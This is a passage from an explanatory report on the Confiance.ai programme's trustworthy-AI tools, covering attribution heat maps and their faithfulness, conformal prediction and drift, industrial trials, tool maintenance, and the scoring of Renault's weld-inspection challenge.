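The programme's researchers disagree on whether to test or prove first. The end-to-end method puts tests first, but Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, recommend trying a proof first and using adversarial attacks where a proof isn't feasible. Testing first seems better for large networks, because a single counterexample makes attempting a proof pointless. By default, PyRAT tries random points and attacks before the analysis, and on CIFAR-100 this search found all 12 counterexamples.

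### Explaining a decision by masking

A robust model can still have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the clamp beside the weld. Attribution methods try to reveal such shortcuts by scoring the importance of each part of the input. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map.

Saimple is the explainability tool documented as part of the catalogue. It visualises a model's decisions and also analyses robustness. Xplique, an open-source library, is better documented, but its link to Confiance.ai is looser. Several researchers from IRT Saint Exupéry, a founder of the programme, co-wrote the paper *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022). But the library is a DEEL product, and the institute's involvement in both projects doesn't establish that Confiance.ai funded or adopted it.

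One simple way to calculate attributions is to cover part of the image and run the model again:

importance of a region = original score − score with the region masked

Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "defective". An engineer covers four regions in turn with a grey patch:

| Region masked | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Weld seam | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Clamp | 0.80 | 0.10 |
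| Metal plate | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Background | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The seam matters most to the model's decision, as it should. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it must run the model once for every region, so a detailed map of a large image takes many runs.

It can also mislead. If the seam has two cracks and the model needs only one of them, covering either crack barely changes the score, so both seem unimportant. The model may also treat a grey patch on bright metal as a hole, in which case the score reflects the patch more than what it covers. Trying several kinds of patch, such as grey, black and blurred, helps reveal this problem.

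### Checking whether a heat map is faithful

A heat map is faithful if it reflects what the model used to make its decision. *Xplique* (2024), a presentation from ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute that took part in DEEL, lists two measures of faithfulness, deletion and insertion.

Deletion removes the regions in order of their importance according to the map and records the score after each step. If the map is right, the score should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. In the weld example, suppose that removing the seam, clamp, plate and background in that order takes the score from 0.90 to 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, the area is 0.30. If a bad map ranked the regions in reverse, the scores would go from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.86, 0.76 and 0.10, and the area would be 0.75.

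Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important regions first, so the score should rise early and a larger area under the curve is better.

These measures are needed because people tend to judge a heat map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. Suppose a model has learned to detect the chalk marks that inspectors leave near bad welds. An explanation method that mostly picks out strong edges would still highlight the seam, which has strong edges. A quality manager would find the map convincing, but the model would be useless on unmarked welds. Deletion would expose the problem, since removing the seam would barely change the score.

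According to the *Xplique* paper, different methods can also produce inconsistent maps, which has raised doubts about whether to trust any of them. The library implements more than 14 methods, so a user can compare several on the same image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly show heat maps as illustrations, without testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

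Deletion and insertion, like masking, rely on altered images, and a model may behave strangely on a photograph with half its regions missing. A good score is therefore only some evidence that a map is faithful. The evidence is stronger when several kinds of patch give similar results.

### Calculating an error margin from past errors

Uncertainty tools estimate how far a prediction may be from the truth. Split conformal prediction does this using the model's errors on examples not used to train it, and works with any kind of model. Capgemini Invent, Inria, Michelin and ENS Paris-Saclay developed MAPIE for this purpose, and DEEL developed a similar library, Puncc.

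Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a pump. After training it, the engineer takes 99 new examples with known temperatures, calculates the size of the error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the error to use is number k in that list:

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

Here n is the number of examples, α is the failure rate the engineer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest error is 4 °C, every future prediction gets a margin of 4 °C on each side, so a prediction of 70 °C becomes an interval from 66 °C to 74 °C.

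The reasoning is short. Add the error on the next prediction to the 99 old ones, which makes 100. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, so the true temperature falls inside the interval. In general:

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

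For classification, the result is a set of labels, and the error is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a weld a 60% probability of being sound and a 40% probability of being defective, the set contains both labels.

The guarantee holds only on average, so, like average accuracy, it can hide poor results under some conditions. If nine-tenths of cases occur by day, a margin that covers 95% of day cases but only 45% of night cases still reaches 90% overall. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, a team's actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. More examples reduce this variation but don't correct the low coverage at night, because night cases need their own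 calibration set.

### What happens when conditions change

The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the old cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. This holds for random draws from one unchanging source, but not if a factory replaces a sensor between the old cases and the new one.

Suppose 60 of the 99 calibration errors were 2 °C or less, and a new sensor doubles every error. The margin is still 4 °C, so the interval now contains the true value only when the error would have been 2 °C or less before the change. Coverage drops from 90% to about 60%, but the intervals are the same width as before and the calculation produces no warning.

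Recalibrating with examples from the new sensor fixes the problem, but someone first has to notice the change. One way to detect it is to keep measuring some true temperatures and count how many fall inside their predicted intervals. This is slow when true values are expensive to obtain or arrive late.

IRT SystemX's UQModels library makes forecasts with error margins and scores how reliable the model is on each new input. IRT SystemX's *Additional informations* places the library in the data engineering step of the "End-to-End Approach", evidently the Confiance.ai programme's method. It rates the forecasting as functionally mature, after successful use on public and synthetic data. It rates the reliability score as exploratory and of low maturity, with encouraging results on some industrial datasets but no published figures.

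## Who uses the tools and who maintains them

Most public accounts of companies using these tools come from the programme's own partners, and nearly all describe trials. A trial shows that a tool can run on a company's data. Routine use is stronger evidence, because it means people still rely on the results after the researchers have left, for decisions such as whether a car can leave the production line.

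### Industrial trials

Renault's weld inspection is the best-documented case. IRT SystemX reported in March 2024 that programme partners had evaluated the robustness, explainability and monitoring of the AI system for this inspection. But the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's later *Renault Welding inspection* states that a human operator still inspects the welds, for safety-related legal reasons. The AI system would approve the welds it could classify with high confidence and leave the rest to the operator. These sources are good evidence that the system was seriously tested, but they don't show that it has taken over any inspections.

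Air Liquide's bottle counting has the only published performance figure, "precision rates higher than 98%". The system makes night photographs look like daytime ones and removes raindrops and snowflakes before counting, so the company did not have to retrain its counting model. IRT SystemX also reports fewer errors on night shifts, but does not give the earlier error rate, the number of photographs or the length of the test.

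Even the meaning of "precision" is uncertain. In machine learning, it is the share of detections that are correct. If a yard holds 1,000 bottles and a model detects 800 of them with no false detections, its precision is 100% but the inventory is 200 bottles short. The French word *précision* can also mean accuracy in general, which may be what Air Liquide measured. Without a baseline or a test design, the figure is weak evidence that the programme's methods improved the count.

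Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial images. Its engineers checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and measured performance using the trust attributes that the end-to-end method recommends. IRT SystemX gives no results and describes the work as "initial steps" towards industrial rollout, so this was also a trial. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* reproduces a diagram from the programme's Body of Knowledge, but this is not evidence that Thales engineers use the tools. It does suggest that the method has influenced the company's engineering, although the lead author, Juliette Mattioli, also chaired the programme's steering committee.

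Of the tools in the catalogue, DQM-ML is the one reported to be closest to routine use. In October 2025 IRT SystemX announced that Naval Group and Valeo had integrated the library into their end-to-end methodologies. This could mean that their projects now routinely check data with DQM-ML, or only that a manual lists it as an option. IRT SystemX named no product or dataset and quoted neither company, so the only source for the claim is one of the library's developers.

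### From the programme to the association

The partners announced in March 2024 that they would create a foundation to keep the tools available and improve them. The programme ended that September, and Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led a one-year incubation that followed. France 2030, the state investment plan that had funded the programme, also supported the incubation. The programme's other seven founders, including Airbus, Renault and CEA, did not lead the incubation, although Renault supplied the data for a public challenge.

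The European Trustworthy AI Association was created in September 2025 after an incubation period. During that period, according to the association, its organisers tried out a membership model and delivered four quarterly increments, with about 30 open-source releases. A release is one published version of a product, so the same tool can account for several. Eight tools updated every quarter would produce 32 releases over four quarters. The association doesn't say how many tools the releases cover, or how many releases were more than small corrections.

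More than 30 organisations had joined the association by November 2025. They include research laboratories in eight countries (Belgium, Germany, Norway, the Netherlands, Greece, Canada, the United Kingdom and France) and companies in fields such as defence, certification and education. Members share the costs of maintenance, expert support and training. The association's summary does not include its fees or budget, so it is hard to judge how many of the 50 tools it can afford to maintain.

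The association says it is releasing the software under open-source licences. This may not apply to everything partners brought to the programme. PyRAT, for example, was still closed source in 2025.

Other organisations provide some of the support. ActuIA lists compliance tools from Airbus Protect, industrialisation services from Sopra Steria and a specialised master's degree from CentraleSupélec and IRT SystemX. It also reports plans for a start-up that would sell software for managing AI components.

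For 2026, the association planned to recruit more members across Europe and beyond, add tools from members, support users and contribute to standards. Its 2026 profile on b2match, *European Trustworthy AI Association*, describes continuous updates to the portfolio but doesn't give the number of releases or users. The clearest documented delivery since the association was created is a new version of DQM-ML.

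### DQM-ML after the programme

The programme transferred DQM-ML to the association, and SafenAI has since rewritten it with part of the funding from the association.

Version 1 of DQM-ML loaded a whole dataset into memory and crashed on large files, as SafenAI's *Why DQM-ML V2?* explains. Developers had to change the core code to add a metric, and users had to install every supporting package even if they wanted only one metric. The rewritten version 2 reads data in batches, accepts new metrics as plug-ins, and lets users install the parts separately, so a team that only checks tables doesn't need the neural-network software.

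A release candidate of DQM-ML, 2.0.0rc0, appeared on the Python Package Index on 15 April 2026 (PyPI, 2026). SafenAI's *DQM-ML* lists three items as available only in version 1: relative diversity, the Gini-Simpson and Simpson indices, and CMD, a measure of domain gap. SafenAI planned to add the missing metrics before the final 2.0.0, and its *Roadmap & Limitations* gives this work high priority.

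The package index now offers version 2.0.2, but it is unclear whether the gap has closed. PyPI's *DQM-ML CLI Wrapper* gives examples for completeness, representativeness, domain gap and visual features, but none for diversity or CMD. Those two may still be available, because this package is a small wrapper and the metrics are in separate packages. A user can check by installing everything and running `dqm-ml list`, which shows the available metrics.

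A team that depends on a metric missing from version 2 can stay on version 1, but it has to specify the old version number when installing, because both versions have the same package name and an ordinary installation fetches the newest final release. SafenAI's version history lists the 1.0 series as the original library and the 1.1 series as candidates for version 2.

Version 2.0.2 also has no provenance metadata, which is a verifiable record of how a package was built and published. A company developing a critical system may want to build the package itself from source code it has reviewed.

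### Licences, releases and popularity

Responsibility for the tools is spread across several organisations. The table covers six of them.

| Tool | Developer or maintainer | Terms | Latest confirmed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQM-ML | SafenAI for version 2, IRT SystemX for version 1 | Open source | 2.0.2 (2026) |
| Pixano | CEA List | Open source | 0.8.0 (September 2026) |
| DebiAI | IRT SystemX | Open source | Not confirmed |
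| Xplique | DEEL | Open source | Not confirmed |
| PyRAT | CEA | Closed source in 2025, with a free academic licence | Not confirmed |
| Saimple | Numalis | Company product | Not confirmed |

Some open-source licences let a company put the code into a closed-source product, while others require it to publish its changes under certain conditions. A team should therefore read the licence file for the exact version it plans to use. It should also check when the maintainers last fixed a bug.

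Download counts and stars (bookmarks that users give a project on the code-sharing site GitHub) are weak evidence of use in critical systems. If one team's automated tests install a package 50 times a day, they add 12,500 downloads over 250 working days. A company that keeps sensitive work on its own servers, as Safran does, might download a package once and share it with a hundred engineers. Stars measure interest, and people can give them without running the software. A company's account of which version it used, which decision depended on it and what happened in service would be better evidence.

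### The Welding Quality Detection Challenge

The most detailed public example of the programme's approach to evaluation is a 2025 competition based on Renault's weld inspection. The association, then called a foundation, sponsored it, and IRT SystemX organised it with Renault's support. Anyone could enter, and first prize was €4,000.

Competitors built models that classified photographs of welds as "sound", "defective" or "unknown". According to the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the dataset had 22,851 photographs of three types of weld, and only 500 showed defects. A model that labelled every weld "sound" would be right 97.8% of the time but miss every defect.

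To prevent such a model from doing well, the organisers gave each outcome a cost, as the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets out:

| Actual weld | Model answers "sound" | Model answers "defective" | Model answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |
| Defective | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |

These costs determine how sure a model should be before it approves a weld. If p is the probability of a defect, the expected costs of two of the answers are:

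cost of "sound" = 3,000p + 0.4(1 − p)

cost of "unknown" = 41p + 20(1 − p)

They are equal when p is about 0.0066, so the model should approve a weld only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7%. The same calculation for "defective" shows that "unknown" is the cheapest answer between about 0.7% and 41%, and "defective" is the cheapest above about 41%.

Too many "unknown" answers would leave the operator with as much work as before. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, a paper that cites the challenge, combines conformal prediction with a cost calculation to address this problem. According to its abstract, the method avoided catastrophic failures on real weld photographs but was not the best in every setting.

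Cost was only part of the evaluation. The organisers measured six trust attributes and gave each a weight:

| Trust attribute | Weight | What the organisers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Correct answers, the cost of errors, and speed |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Performance under blur, changed brightness, rotation and shifts in position |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | Ability to flag photographs that do not show the weld clearly |
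| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether the model's probabilities match its error rate and help to reduce costs |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Performance on types of weld left out of training |
| Drift | 0.05 | Performance and detection as the photographs gradually get worse |

For each attribute, the organisers converted the measurements to a common scale and combined them. They then adjusted the results so that a poor model would get about 10 out of 100 on most attributes and a good one about 90. The final score is the weighted average:

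score = 0.30 × performance + 0.25 × robustness + 0.20 × monitoring + 0.15 × uncertainty + 0.05 × generalisation + 0.05 × drift

According to the European Trustworthy AI Association, the score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. In the organisers' reference cases, a model that always answers "unknown" scores about 10, and one with 2.5% to 5% classification errors and 5% errors in flagging unusable photographs scores about 90. So 85 is a large improvement, but still slightly below what the organisers call "good".

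An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model with 100 on the first four attributes and zero on generalisation and drift would score 90, higher than the reported 85, even though it would fail on new types of weld and when the camera slowly went out of focus. Renault says the system must never approve a defective weld. A weighted average cannot enforce this, so a company would need a separate minimum for each attribute and a limit on missed defects.

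The individual scores have gaps too. The operational domain allows welds to appear rotated by up to 10 degrees and shifted by up to 100 pixels, but the robustness test rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by no more than 20 pixels in each direction. A model could therefore lose points for failing on rotations outside the domain and still score well if it fails on larger shifts within it.

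*How to build your AI component* describes monitoring models that give each photograph a score, with anything above 1 counting as outside the operational domain. But the evaluation measures only whether unusable photographs score higher than usable ones. A model that gave every usable photograph 0.2 and every unusable one 0.5 would achieve a perfect result without ever raising an alert.

The original challenge page listed explainability as a criterion, and Renault wanted the system to show operators where the defect was. The final formula leaves explainability out, so a model could win without showing this.

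The rise from 30 to 85 is also hard to interpret because the association does not say which model scored 30. The organisers changed the scoring on 13 June 2025, two months into the development phase on the published timetable. If they did not rescore earlier entries, part of the rise could come from the new formula. The evaluation page still shows some of the old formulas, and the weights above may also predate the change.

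Competitors could choose their own methods, so the rise in scores doesn't show that the catalogue's tools improved the models. They could also see their score after each submission and adjust their models to raise it, which tends to fit a model to the photographs used for scoring. Testing the best entries on new photographs from the factory would show how much of the improvement was real.
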